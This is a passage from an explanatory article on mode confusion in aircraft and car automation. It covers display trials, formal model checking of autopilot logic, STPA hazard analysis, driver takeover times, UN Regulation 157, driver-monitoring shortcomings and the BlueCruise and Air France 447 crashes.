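The group with the new display did significantly better than the untrained group on all three measures. The group given only the extra training scored higher on these questions, but with so few pilots the difference could have been chance. The new-display group had the least experience on the MD-11, averaging 604 hours against 1,672 for the untrained group.

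Feary and colleagues acknowledged that the test favoured the new display in another way. Pilots using it had to choose one plain description of the next mode, while the others had to choose two technical labels. The answer sheets also used the new display's wording. The pilots kept the aircraft in its fully automatic mode for as much of the flight as possible, so the trial did not cover the mixtures of programmed and pilot-selected modes that cause much of the trouble. The trial supports using plain descriptions of behaviour, but probably overstates their advantage.

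Li and colleagues tried a smaller change, keeping the 777's existing annunciator and adding a green border around the airspeed, altitude or heading whenever the automation was controlling it. A pilot checking the airspeed would also see whether the automation was controlling it. Twenty people with 40 to 11,000 hours of flying experience watched recordings of an approach to Gatwick in which the modes changed unexpectedly. With the borders, they reported less mental effort, and each look at the display was shorter.

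The researchers took the shorter looks to mean that people understood the display more quickly. That is plausible, but when the 747 pilots glanced briefly at their annunciator, they often failed to understand it, and the 777 pilots tended to look longer at the indications they later remembered. A test that required people to act on the mode, rather than only watch, would better settle the question.

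### Mumaw's interpreter display

Randall Mumaw, who helped run the 747 study while at Boeing, later proposed an extra display to help crews understand the automation. *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion* (Mumaw, 2021) describes a simple graphic that would show what the automation is doing now and what it will do next, two things pilots often ask. Pilots would not have to work this out from the names of the modes.

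The "Plan B" in the title refers to fitting this display to existing aircraft. Mumaw argues that researchers have known about the flaws of current interfaces for more than three decades, and that several redesigns have reduced pilots' errors. But manufacturers have changed little, for economic reasons. A new interface is harder to certify and requires more training. It could also prevent pilots from flying old and new versions of an aircraft on the same qualification, which airlines value.

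An extra display can leave the existing annunciator in place, so it should be easier to introduce than a complete redesign. But it gives crews one more thing to look at, and it would have to predict accurately what the automation will do, including the unusual transitions that crews most need to know about. Mumaw's paper covers only an initial evaluation, so the MD-11 trial is more useful evidence that this kind of display improves understanding.

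### The cost of more alerts

Designers could add a sound to alert pilots who miss a silent mode label, but a sound for every change would mostly signal changes the pilots had just made, since they commanded 59% of mode changes themselves in Björklund's study. Limiting the sound to changes the automation initiates would help, though crews expect many of those too.

A sound that conveys the state of one task can also interfere with others. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which a continuous sound had this effect on operators. Operators who hear too many unimportant alerts may also learn to dismiss them, a risk on any ship with as many false alarms as the USS John S. McCain had.

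Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, rank the ways a machine can intervene from least to most assertive: displaying information without comment, highlighting it, making a recommendation, interrupting until the user responds, stopping the work, and taking control. They advise designers to weigh the harm of a misleading interruption and to have the machine intervene no more assertively than the situation needs.

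For modes, this suggests a quiet visual change when the automation does what the operator asked, and a sound when it drops a protection, gives up control or can no longer reach its target. The FAA's guidance on flight guidance systems similarly suggests briefly boxing or flashing a newly active mode and keeping sounds for special cases.

### The limits of training

In 2000 Mumaw saw better training as the short-term remedy and new interfaces as a slower one. He argued in his slides that airlines taught pilots how to operate the automation but not why it behaved as it did or when to use each mode. More than 20 years later, a specialist in Sarter's discussions said that training still presented automation as "a sequence of button pushes".

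Better explanations would probably have helped the nine 747 pilots who saw VNAV ALT and did nothing, but pilots can only learn so much. Researchers counted 289 rules for how the MD-11 chose its vertical modes and targets, and Riley reports that the pilots' training material covered fewer than half of them. Teaching all 289 would be impractical, and pilots would forget the ones that rarely applied. Training works best when designers have already reduced the number of modes and made the rest easier to tell apart.

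### What airworthiness rules and marine standards require

Two sections of the US legal rules for large aircraft set requirements for modes, and Europe's certification specifications have closely matching paragraphs under the same numbers. Section 25.1329, whose current US version dates from 2006, covers autopilots and autothrottles. The manufacturer must give pilots an indication of the current mode, any armed modes, and transitions and reversions, and a switch's position does not count as an indication. Controls and displays must also minimise confusion about what the system is doing.

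The section addresses some of the earlier accidents. An autopilot may not create a potential hazard when a pilot overpowers the controls, as happened at Nagoya, and the system must have a means of avoiding speeds too far outside the normal range. Regulators had approved the A300 and the 777 long before these requirements took effect.

Section 25.1302, which the FAA adopted in 2013 after Europe introduced its own version, applies to cockpit equipment more generally. The equipment must behave predictably and unambiguously, and it must let the crew intervene. As far as practicable, it must also help the crew manage errors that designers can reasonably expect.

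Neither section specifies how many pilots must be able to predict what the automation will do. Pilots using the MD-11's existing display correctly identified the automation's current behaviour only 60% of the time, and the rules do not settle whether that would be good enough, so the regulator has to judge each design from the manufacturer's analysis and tests. The rules also do not explicitly require a display to show why a mode changed.

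The international SOLAS convention requires designers of merchant ships' bridges to aim to show the operational status of automated functions, but it does not bind warships such as the McCain. ASTM F1166, which the NTSB recommended to the US Navy, is a standard for designing ships and their equipment around the people who use them. It covers controls, displays and alarms, as well as physical features such as ladders and valves. The standard is voluntary unless a customer, regulator or contract requires it.

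### The 2025 heuristics

Jalaeian and colleagues go further than the aviation rules. For modes, they say a display should show the current mode, its goals, how the system works in that mode and the conditions that will make it switch to another. In separate guidelines, they say users should be able to predict what the automation will do next, and displays should help people notice when the automation has misread the situation, even if it cannot detect this itself. One way is to compare the automation's data with other information about the world.

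These are three of 14 heuristics, or rules of thumb for judging a design. The team drew them from a review of 120 articles and revised them after trials with two groups of practitioners. Eight people used an early version to assess five designs, and another 13 each used a later version to assess two technologies. The trials tested whether designers could understand and apply the heuristics, not whether following them reduces mode errors, so they remain expert judgement informed by earlier research.

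Their guideline on modes is also hard to apply literally to a system with hundreds of transition rules, because a display that listed every condition for leaving the current mode would be unreadable. Pilots in the 747 study needed to know only that the aircraft would not start descending by itself, and they needed to know this before they reached the point of descent.

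## Finding mode confusion before a system is used

A computer can search hundreds of transition rules, too many for a person to check by eye, for places where an operator is likely to be wrong about what the machine will do. Engineers first describe the machine as a set of states and the events that move it from one state to another. They then describe the operator's understanding in the same way, usually with fewer states. A program applies the same events to both descriptions and reports any sequence after which the machine would behave differently from what the operator expects.

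Autopilots suit this treatment because most of their software already consists of rules. *Pilot autopilot interaction* reports that logical statements make up more than 80% of the code in modern automatic flight control systems, and continuous equations make up the rest.

### A worked example

Suppose an autopilot has three modes. Climb mode flies at the vertical speed the pilot has selected, capture mode gradually levels the aircraft off as it nears a target altitude, and hold mode keeps it level. Climb mode can run with a target armed, meaning that the autopilot will stop the climb at that altitude, or with no target, so there are four states in all. This table gives the state that follows each event during a single climb.

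| Current state | Pilot changes the vertical speed | Aircraft nears the target | Aircraft reaches the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb, target armed | Climb, target armed | Capture | Cannot happen before capture |
| Capture | Climb, no target | Capture | Hold |
| Climb, no target | Climb, no target | Climb, no target | Climb, no target |
| Hold | End of example | End of example | End of example |

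Suppose a pilot thinks that the vertical speed control sets how fast the aircraft climbs and the altitude setting determines where it stops. This pilot's mental model has only two states, "will level off" and "level". In this model, the aircraft moves from the first to the second when it reaches the target altitude, and nothing else changes the state.

The pilot's model leaves out capture mode, which is not necessarily a mistake. If the aircraft always levelled off, the pilot would not need to know that a separate mode made it do so. The comparison therefore needs a rule for which of the pilot's states agree with which of the aircraft's. "Will level off" agrees with capture and with climb with an armed target, and "level" agrees with hold. Climb with no target agrees with neither of the pilot's states.

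The program starts both descriptions at the beginning of the climb and tries the events in every possible order. Four machine states and two expectations make eight combinations, and the search can reach five of them. The machine state and the expectation disagree in two of those five, and the shortest sequence that leads to a disagreement has two events.

| Event | Autopilot | Pilot expects | Agreement |
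|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Climb, target armed | Will level off | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the target | Capture | Will level off | Yes |
| Pilot changes the vertical speed | Climb, no target | Will level off | No |
| Aircraft reaches the target | Climb, no target | Level | No |

The pilot is wrong about what the aircraft will do from the moment they change the vertical speed, but the aircraft does nothing unusual until it flies through the target altitude. The same change a few seconds earlier would have been harmless.

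Changing one cell of the first table removes the mismatch. If the pilot changes the vertical speed during capture, the corrected autopilot stays in capture and keeps its target. It can then never reach climb without a target, and the three remaining combinations all agree.

With this correction, a pilot who asks for a faster climb sees no change and may be surprised in a different way. The search cannot detect this problem because neither description includes the rate of climb. The autopilot could instead follow the pilot's command by returning to climb mode with the target still armed. But the aircraft is already close to the target, so the autopilot might switch straight back to capture, or the aircraft might be climbing too fast to level off in time. Engineers would have to check both possibilities with the equations of flight.

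### The MD-88 case

The example is a simplified version of the MD-80 family's altitude problem. In a NASA study, 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour trips in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. Everett Palmer described five cases from the study in which an aircraft strayed from its assigned altitude, and Rushby analysed one of them.

The crew had levelled off at 2,100 feet after a missed approach, and a controller cleared them to climb to 5,000. The captain set the new altitude, which armed the autopilot to level off there, and began climbing at about 2,000 feet per minute. Passing 4,000 feet, he switched to a mode that holds airspeed. Three seconds later, the autopilot entered capture mode to begin levelling off and disarmed the target altitude. A tenth of a second later, the captain set a climb of about 4,000 feet per minute, which took the autopilot out of capture mode with the target still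 disarmed. As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, he said, "Oops, it didn't arm." The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

The target had in fact armed, but the autopilot had since dropped it. The display showed this by removing the letters ALT from one window and adding the name of the capture mode in another. Nobody can read a display and stop a hand movement in a tenth of a second, so a more prominent label would not have helped this crew, and the design had to change.

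Rushby modeled the autopilot in Murφ, a program from Stanford University that explores every state a system can reach. He needed only two variables for the machine: which of four modes controlled the climb, and whether the target was armed. A third recorded whether the pilot expected the aircraft to level off. Murφ checked whether the pilot expected it to level off when, and only when, the target was armed or capture was active. It found the sequence of events that had surprised the captain in 0.24 seconds on a late-1990s desktop computer.

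Repairing the design proved harder than finding the fault, because each of the first two repairs left or created another mismatch.

| Design | Sequence that exposes a mismatch | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Arm the target, approach it, select vertical speed | The pilot expects to level off, but the aircraft keeps climbing |
| Target stays armed until the autopilot enters hold mode | Arm the target, press altitude hold | The pilot thinks the target is still armed, but it is not |
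| Pressing altitude hold no longer cancels the target | Arm the target, approach it, press the arming button again | The pilot thinks the level-off is cancelled, but it continues |
| Autopilot also ignores the arming button during capture | None | The two descriptions agree in all seven reachable states |

Leveson and Palmer (1997) proposed the first repair after modelling the software formally and examining the model by hand. They found the original fault but did not report the altitude-hold problem in their repair, although they had warned that the repair might conflict with other goals. A computer can check a revised design in minutes, so engineers can test every idea.

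Rushby did not know whether his description matched the real MD-88, and he chose the last repair for its simplicity. His model also has no speeds or distances, so a check that finds no error can miss behavior that is impossible for a real aircraft. In the final design, for example, a pilot can still leave capture mode by selecting a climb of 4,000 feet per minute. The autopilot then goes directly into hold mode when the aircraft reaches its target altitude, but a real aircraft climbing that fast cannot level off instantly.

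Rushby also modeled a forgetful pilot by adding a rule that could reverse the pilot's belief about the target at any moment. A light on the panel showed whether the target was armed. The program found no surprises after the pilot's actions if the pilot read the light before each one. The eye-tracking studies of airline crews suggest that few pilots would check the light that consistently.

### Leveson's list of risky features

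Engineers can also look for design features that commonly cause trouble. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson and colleagues identified six kinds that can lead to mode confusion. Most of them appear in accidents and studies involving airliners and cars.

| Feature | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous interface | The A320's descent window showed nearly the same digits for an angle and a rate |
| Inconsistent behaviour | The 777's autothrottle guards against low speed in most conditions but not in HOLD |
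| Indirect mode transition | Degani's cruise control took over again when the car slowed to 40 mph |
| Lack of feedback | Nothing directly alerted the Nagoya crew that the stabiliser was opposing the elevators |
| Limits on the operator's authority | A 737-300 pilot cannot leave a locked-on approach mode by pressing its button again |
| Unintended side effect | Changing the MD-88's vertical speed during capture cancels the target altitude |

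A reviewer can search a specification for indirect transitions without having to work out what pilots think. But this search also flags many harmless features, since crews expect most automatic mode changes. After studying the MD-88, Leveson's group concluded that to identify mode confusion errors they needed a simple model of the operator's view of the software as well as a description of the software itself.

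Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, in *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, tried this on a larger system. They described the descent logic of a flight management system, starting from an MD-11 pilot's guide and inventing much of the detail. They compared the steps in the pilot's task, the behaviour the guide would lead a pilot to expect, and the behaviour in the software specification.

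One mismatch concerned an aircraft that was descending too fast to meet a speed limit. If it was still over the limit 750 feet above the altitude where the limit applied, the system stopped the descent until the speed dropped. A message on the keyboard unit reported the excess speed, but the mode annunciation stayed the same, so the pilot had no direct indication that the mode had changed. The team suggested displaying a message whenever the system stopped or restarted a descent.

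Another problem was that only one of a pair of messages required the pilot to act. "ADD DRAG" meant that the aircraft was more than five knots too fast and the pilot had to extend the speed brakes. "REDUCE DRAG" meant that it was too slow, but the pilot did not have to do anything because the system would add thrust if the speed fell further. The pilot's guide and the specification also gave different conditions for leaving cruise and starting an early descent.

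The system was partly invented, so the findings are not evidence of a fault in the MD-11. Rodriguez and colleagues also left it to human-factors experts to decide which findings would matter to pilots. Manufacturers may find the comparison with the guide the easiest part to adopt, because they have to write both documents anyway.

### Degani and Heymann's test

Asaf Degani, the driver in the cruise control incident, worked with the computer scientist Michael Heymann on a more general test of whether the display and manual give users enough information to do a particular task. Users only have to track the differences inside the machine that matter for the task.

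The test combines the machine with the user's model, much as in the altitude example, and looks for faulty combined states. Heymann and Degani define two of these in *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces*. In an error state, the user's model gives the wrong mode. In a blocking state, the machine can make a displayed change that the user's model does not include. Their wider work adds the augmenting state, in which the user's model includes a change that the machine will not make. For example, a 737-300 pilot might expect the approach button to disengage a locked-on approach when it will not.

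Heymann and Degani demonstrate the method on a vehicle transmission with eight internal states, grouped into low, medium and high speeds. The driver changes speed with a lever, and the transmission switches automatically between the states within each speed. Pushing the lever up selects medium from two of the three low states, but high from the third. If the display shows only LOW, even a driver who has memorised the manual cannot predict which speed pushing the lever up will select.

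One remedy they consider is to divide LOW into two displayed modes, one for each outcome. Their larger aim is a procedure that generates the simplest display and manual that still let the user do the task correctly. Such a procedure would make Jalaeian and colleagues' guideline on modes easier to apply by identifying which conditions the display can leave out.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

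Leveson also developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which covers more of the system but relies on people to do the searching. Analysts draw a diagram of everyone and everything that controls the process, with the commands each can give and the feedback each receives. For every command, they ask when it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, or to get its timing or duration wrong. They then work out why a person or computer might do so, and write requirements to prevent it.

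*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) applies the method to a robot used in breast imaging. It explains that when the controller is a person, analysts usually consider whether feedback may be missing, late or unclear, whether the operator may misunderstand how the system behaves, and whether the procedures may contain mistakes. The resulting requirements might call for a clearer display, a time limit or a confirmation step, and are worded so that engineers can test whether the system meets them.

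In *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion*, Bishop, Harrington and colleagues (2023) adapted STPA to focus on what operators believe about the automation. They used the Boeing 777 autopilot to show how analysts can find inappropriate feedback and write requirements to correct it.

For the crash of Asiana 214, analysts would list leaving the thrust levers at idle as the dangerous action, and the pilot's false belief about the autothrottle as a reason for it. They could require an alert when the aircraft is slowing down and neither the autothrottle nor the autopilot is controlling its speed.

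This is easy to work out after the accident, and Bishop and colleagues were writing ten years later. Their 777 example suggests that the method organises the reasoning well, but it is weaker evidence that analysts would have found the danger in advance. STPA can cover training and management as well as software, and it does not require a complete list of machine states. But its results may differ between teams of analysts, whereas a program that searches the same model twice gives the same result.

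### Simulator trials and incident reports

Incident reports had already revealed the MD-88 problem without a formal model. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, pilots had described this kind of error in many reports to NASA's confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System. But such reports arrive only after an aircraft is in service, and only from crews who noticed the problem and chose to report it.

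Simulator trials can take place earlier, and they include factors such as distraction, habit and tiredness, which a simple model of the pilot leaves out. But twenty-two crews flying for two hours each will try only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. Rodriguez and colleagues add that dangerous errors are rare, and that people use automation differently as they get used to it, so a trial with newcomers may miss the mistakes that experienced operators make.

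Rushby argued that a complete search of a simplified model generally finds more faults than a partial test of the real system. His evidence came from computer hardware and communication protocols, where engineers do not have to guess what a person is thinking. The MD-88 analysis does not fairly compare the two methods either, because Rushby knew about the simulator incident before choosing which modes to describe. The faults the search found in the repaired designs are better evidence for it, because he had not set out to find them.

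The methods work well together. In *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013) combined a search of this kind with a simulation to use the strengths of both. A manufacturer could search the mode logic while it is still easy to change, then give test pilots the sequences that the search identifies as risky. It could then use the pilots' mistakes to improve the operator models for the next search.

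### What a search can miss

The operator model is an assumption, and if it is wrong, the search may find nothing. Engineers can base the model on training material or known pilot errors. AeroSafety World (2008) quotes a Boeing report which found that some pilots wrongly assume every vertical navigation mode takes its altitude targets from the programmed flight plan. An engineer could write that belief as a model and test a new autopilot against it, but cannot do the same for beliefs that nobody has thought of.

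Rushby answered that the search does not have to reproduce any particular pilot's thinking. A design that conflicts with a simple and reasonable expectation is worth re-examining even if no pilot has yet made the mistake. This is a persuasive reason to use the search to find faults, but it cannot support a claim that a design has none.

Operators' beliefs are also less definite than the states in a model. A pilot may be fairly sure that the target is armed, or remember that capture behaves oddly without remembering how. Cui's *A Formal Approach to the Analysis of Human-Machine Interaction with Fuzzy Logic* proposes a tool that searches for mode confusion using operator models in which a statement can be partly true. Someone still has to choose the degrees of belief, which may be harder to justify than a yes or no.

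The number of states can also double with each added yes-or-no variable, so 25 variables allow about 34 million combinations and 40 allow about a trillion. Rushby described searches of tens of millions of states as routine, and methods that handle many states at once can go much further. Even so, engineers have to simplify, for example by replacing the exact altitude with "near the target" and "at the target". Software without a fixed list of states, such as a learned model, is even harder to describe this way.

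Even when the machine behaves exactly as the operator's mental model predicts, the operator may miss an event that should update that model. AeroSafety World reports that Boeing's research found pilots missed 30% to 40% of the mode changes that the display highlighted. Rushby acknowledged that his method could not address excessive demands on attention or difficulty recalling the right model.

A company also has to act on what it finds. A paper on the 737 MAX co-written by Mumaw suggests modelling the different perspectives on a system during its design, to reveal gaps and conflicts between them. Comparing MCAS with the pilots' training would have exposed an obvious gap, but Boeing already knew what its training covered. A formal comparison might still have made the consequences harder to dismiss, especially if it had included a false sensor reading.

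### Work from 2025 and 2026

*Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) tries to reduce the guesswork in the operator model. It starts with a cognitive model, a computer simulation of how a person perceives and decides, and uses a program to learn a smaller state machine from it. A second program uses that state machine to produce a strategy for when the automation or the person should have control. Simulations then test the strategy with the original cognitive model, and any failure becomes a counterexample for correcting both the state machine and the strategy. This is more systematic than writing the operator model by hand, but the result still depends on how well the cognitive model represents real people.

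Other work applies hazard analysis before a detailed design exists. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) uses a diagram of the tasks that people and automation share. At each point where information passes between the two, analysts consider a standard set of failures. In the paper's example, software recommends a new order for aircraft to land, and a person decides whether to follow it. One possible failure is that the recommended order keeps changing. The analysts trace the effects of this failure through to the person's choice between the recommendation and their own judgement. Along the way, they look for anything that would make the failure less harmful, such as a later stage that could steady the recommendation by ignoring small fluctuations.

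*Designing Safe Highly Automated Human-Machine* (Poh, Leveson and Copeland, 2025) uses STPA to decide what a pilot should do in a proposed rotorcraft. It first lists the control responsibilities needed to fly the aircraft safely, then compares different ways of dividing them between the pilot and the automation. At this stage designers can still avoid a confusing division of control instead of adding a label to explain it. They would need trials with pilots to find out whether the division they choose leads to fewer errors.

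Ships with little or no crew are too new for engineers to learn much from their past accidents. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) notes that STPA does not need a lot of historical safety data, which makes it promising for these ships. The review also describes STPA-cog, a version that adds a model of how operators take in information and make decisions. With this model, analysts can consider why the person supervising a ship might misjudge a situation, as well as which commands would be dangerous.

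## Handing control back to a person

Even a system with no known mode problems can encounter a situation that its automation cannot handle, and then a person has to take over. A driver who has been reading must notice the signal to take over, look at the road, understand the traffic, decide what to do, act, and bring the car under stable control. These steps overlap. For example, a startled driver may brake before looking properly and then have to make sense of the road while the car is slowing.

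### Time to act and time to regain control

Most studies time only part of this sequence. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles on takeovers in Level 3 cars, defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first conscious input. Researchers usually detect that input when the steering wheel turns more than two degrees or the brake pedal moves more than 10% of the way, so a driver who steers in the wrong direction can still count as having taken over.

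Drivers can take a while even to look at the road after a takeover request, because the request itself draws their eyes to the dashboard. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (Cai, Demir et al., 2026) cites a study in which people looked at the road 75% of the time when driving manually and 41% when the car drove itself. After a takeover request, the share of time they spent looking at the instruments rose to 40% before falling again.

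*When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) measured how long drivers took to clear a hazard after their first input. In a simulator, a voice asked 38 people to take over because of either a crashed car blocking a lane or a pedestrian who walked into the road and stopped. Clearing the hazard took about 15 seconds with the pedestrian and 8.6 with the crashed car. Holding a conversation or doing a memory task beforehand made no significant difference, but this measure would miss any delay those tasks caused before the first input. A longer time is also not always worse, since a driver who waits for a pedestrian is being careful.

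Drivers can take even longer to steer steadily. In 2014, Natasha Merat and colleagues at the University of Leeds reported that drivers in a simulator needed 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after resuming control.

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) analyzes recordings of 364 drivers in Level 2 cars on real roads. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle in front when the automation disengaged. In 78.5% of these cases, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell lower in the five seconds afterward than in the five seconds before. Half of the conflicts ended within about 2.1 seconds, but roughly a quarter lasted more than five.

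Some of that decline is unsurprising, because people often intervene when a gap is closing, and brakes take time to work. The drivers may also be unusual, since the recordings came from cars with openpilot, driver-assistance software that enthusiasts install themselves. But these drivers were already supposed to be watching the road, and most intervened without being asked, so someone who has been watching a film is unlikely to do better.

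| Study | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues' review | Takeover request | First conscious input | 2.7 s on average |
| Wang and Zhou | Automation disengages | Conflict with the car ahead ends | 2.1 s (median) |
| Azimi and colleagues | First input | Driver clears the hazard | 8.6 s or 15 s on average |
| Merat and colleagues | Driver resumes control | Steering is stable | 35 to 40 s |

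### What makes drivers slower

The 2.7-second average in Liang and colleagues' review comes from an earlier analysis of 520 results, in which the averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Manufacturers' reports on 1,143 takeovers in real cars gave shorter averages, from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Averages also don't show how long the slowest people take. Wang and Zhou cite an experiment with no urgent hazard in which individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

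The review identifies 23 influences on takeover time. Some concern the task, such as traffic, weather and the design of the warning, and others concern the driver, such as fatigue, age and trust in the automation. In one experiment, younger drivers took an average of 2.6 seconds in light traffic and 3.5 seconds in heavy traffic, while a phone conversation added less than half a second. In another, people watching a video responded in 2.4 seconds to a visual warning and 1.9 seconds when the car also vibrated. One study found that older drivers were slower, but another found no significant difference by age.

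Drivers also respond more slowly when they have more time. When researchers gave drivers three seconds before the hazard, the drivers acted after 2.1 seconds on average, but with 11 seconds they took 3.5. A fast response may therefore show only that the driver was rushed.

The same team tested this interval in a simulator with 57 people in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025). The car travelled at 100 km/h and issued a takeover request seven seconds before it would reach a crash ahead, and the driver then had to change lanes. Everyone avoided a collision, but heavier traffic led to harder braking and smaller safety margins. People drove most smoothly and felt safest when five or six seconds remained after their first input.

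The researchers suggest that carmakers predict each driver's takeover time and add a margin of about five or six seconds. The experiment provides limited support for this. Everyone had seven seconds in total, so only drivers who responded within two had five or six left. They may have been better or more alert drivers, and an extra five seconds might not help a slow driver as much.

Most participants wanted more than seven seconds. The team fitted a line to their answers:

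preferred total time = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14

By this formula, someone who takes two seconds to act wants 7.9 seconds in total, and someone who takes five wants 10.4.

### The ten-second rule

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) governs cars that drive themselves within a lane on motorways and similar roads, at up to 130 km/h. It has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to United Nations treaty records. Under the regulation, a car that needs its driver to take over issues a "transition demand" and keeps driving while it waits. The demand must combine a visual signal with a sound or vibration. Within four seconds it must become more insistent and, if the car is moving, include a vibration. Films and games on the car's own screens must stop as soon as the demand begins.

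If the driver does not respond to the demand to take over, the car begins to stop itself, but no sooner than ten seconds after the demand began. At 130 km/h it would cover 361 metres in that time. For an event the system knows about in advance, such as its motorway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. After a severe failure the car may start stopping immediately, so the driver may have less than ten seconds to take over.

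Ten seconds is almost four times the average takeover time and three seconds more than most experiments allow, but it would still be too short for the slowest people in the experiment that had no urgent hazard. Liang and colleagues' formula implies that anyone who takes more than about 4.5 seconds to act would also want longer. Missing the deadline need not be dangerous, because the car then slows itself down.

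A driver who responds in time without understanding the situation may be in more danger. The United Nations rules partly address this. During a transition demand, taking hold of the wheel switches the system off only if the car also detects that the driver is attentive, for example because the driver is looking mainly at the road. The car can detect where the driver is looking, but not whether the driver understands the traffic. A driver who is holding the wheel and brakes harder than the system does can also switch it off without the attentiveness check.

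### Level 2 used as Level 3

The same regulation removes one source of mode confusion. When the Level 3 system switches off, the car must not automatically change to another mode that continues to steer or control its speed. Otherwise, a driver who missed the change could feel the car still steering and keep reading.

Drivers can also misunderstand a car that never goes beyond Level 2. At both Level 2 and Level 3, the car steers and keeps its distance from other traffic, and some Level 2 systems let drivers take their hands off the wheel. The legal difference is that a Level 2 driver must watch the road throughout, but drivers can't see this difference in normal use.

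A system's name and marketing can lead people to overestimate what it can do. In 2020, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety and the University of Utah described the same Level 2 system to 90 people in two ways. One group heard it called "AutonoDrive", with an emphasis on its abilities, and the other heard it called "DriveAssist", with an emphasis on its limits. In the first group, 42% said the name made them think the car could drive itself, compared with 4% in the second. In a 2022 survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, 53% of regular users of General Motors' hands-free Super Cruise said they were comfortable treating their car as self-driving. The figure was 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, which required hands on the wheel. People who want to do other things while driving may choose hands-free cars, so the design may not explain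 the whole gap.

People who have been told a system's limits may still fail to take over. In 2018, Trent Victor and colleagues published test-track experiments with a car that drove very reliably but needed supervision. After about 30 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved away to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag in the lane. The drivers had been told about the system's limits, and reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers expected the car to deal with the object and hit it while looking straight at it.

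Two fatal crashes in 2024 resembled that experiment. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes how Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system, hit stationary cars at more than 70 mph in San Antonio and Philadelphia. Three people in the other cars died. In both cases a vehicle ahead had just swerved around the stationary car, and neither the Ford nor its driver braked.

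BlueCruise has a hands-free mode for certain motorways and a hands-required mode for other roads, with a different icon for each. Above 65 mph, its cruise control ignores stationary vehicles, because engineers feared that it would mistake signs and bridges for cars and brake unnecessarily. The owner's manual does not mention this limitation, so a driver who had seen the car slow for traffic hundreds of times had little reason to suspect it.

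The San Antonio driver does not seem to have been confused about the mode, at least earlier in the trip. The car switched from hands-free to hands-required twice, and both times he put a hand on the wheel within two seconds. The NTSB attributed the crash to his overreliance on the automation, which led to distraction, probably by the navigation display. In the Philadelphia crash, it blamed alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, as well as overreliance and distraction, probably by a phone. That driver was also going about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone. Both drivers treated a Level 2 car like a Level 3 car, which people can do even when they know the rules.

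NHTSA had reached a related conclusion about Tesla's Autopilot in 2024, when it found a safety gap between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. NHTSA also had three open investigations of BlueCruise when the NTSB published its findings on that system, Shepardson reported for Reuters. Ford pointed out that one driver was drunk and said it would seriously consider the recommendations.

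### Driver monitoring

A driver-monitoring system checks whether the driver is paying attention by sensing force on the steering wheel or by watching the driver's face with a camera. The Mach-E's camera system warned drivers who looked away from the road for more than five seconds. But the timer restarted whenever the system detected a glance at the road of at least 0.2 seconds, so a driver could look elsewhere 96% of the time without getting a warning.

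The San Antonio driver came close to this. In the last five seconds he looked ahead three times, for a total of 0.4 seconds at most. The system classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. In Philadelphia, the camera could not detect whether the driver was looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it. The NTSB asked Ford to make its system add up short distractions over a longer period and detect objects in the driver's line of sight. It also asked NHTSA to require effective monitoring in all new cars with Level 2 systems.

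Regulation 157 takes a different approach because a Level 3 driver may look away. The car has to detect at least two signs within every 30 seconds that the driver is available, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. If it can't, it warns the driver, and if the driver doesn't respond within 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. These checks should detect a driver who has fallen asleep, but not one who is awake and absorbed in a film.

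Cameras monitor a driver's attention better than steering sensors. In tests that AAA published in 2022, cars with cameras warned an inattentive driver about 50 seconds sooner than cars with steering sensors, and the test drivers were attentive for about five times as much of the drive. Drivers who tried to fool the systems could still do so for more than two minutes with a camera, compared with more than five minutes with a steering sensor.

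Those results measure attention rather than crashes, and Victor's experiment suggests that attentive drivers can still crash. American crash reporting is still too uneven for a meaningful comparison of crash rates between monitoring systems. Tesla accounts for about 85% of the Level 2 crashes reported to NHTSA since 2021, largely because its cars report crashes automatically, whereas Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an internet forum. Monitoring is still worth having because a driver who is not looking has almost no chance of responding, but it cannot correct a driver's belief that the car will brake.

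### Air France 447

Airline pilots may get no warning before a handover. On 1 June 2009, Air France 447 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had recently left the cockpit to rest, leaving two co-pilots in charge. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, and the automatic thrust control soon followed. About a second later, one co-pilot said he had the controls.

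The crew took over in one second, which is an excellent time, but never regained stable control. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

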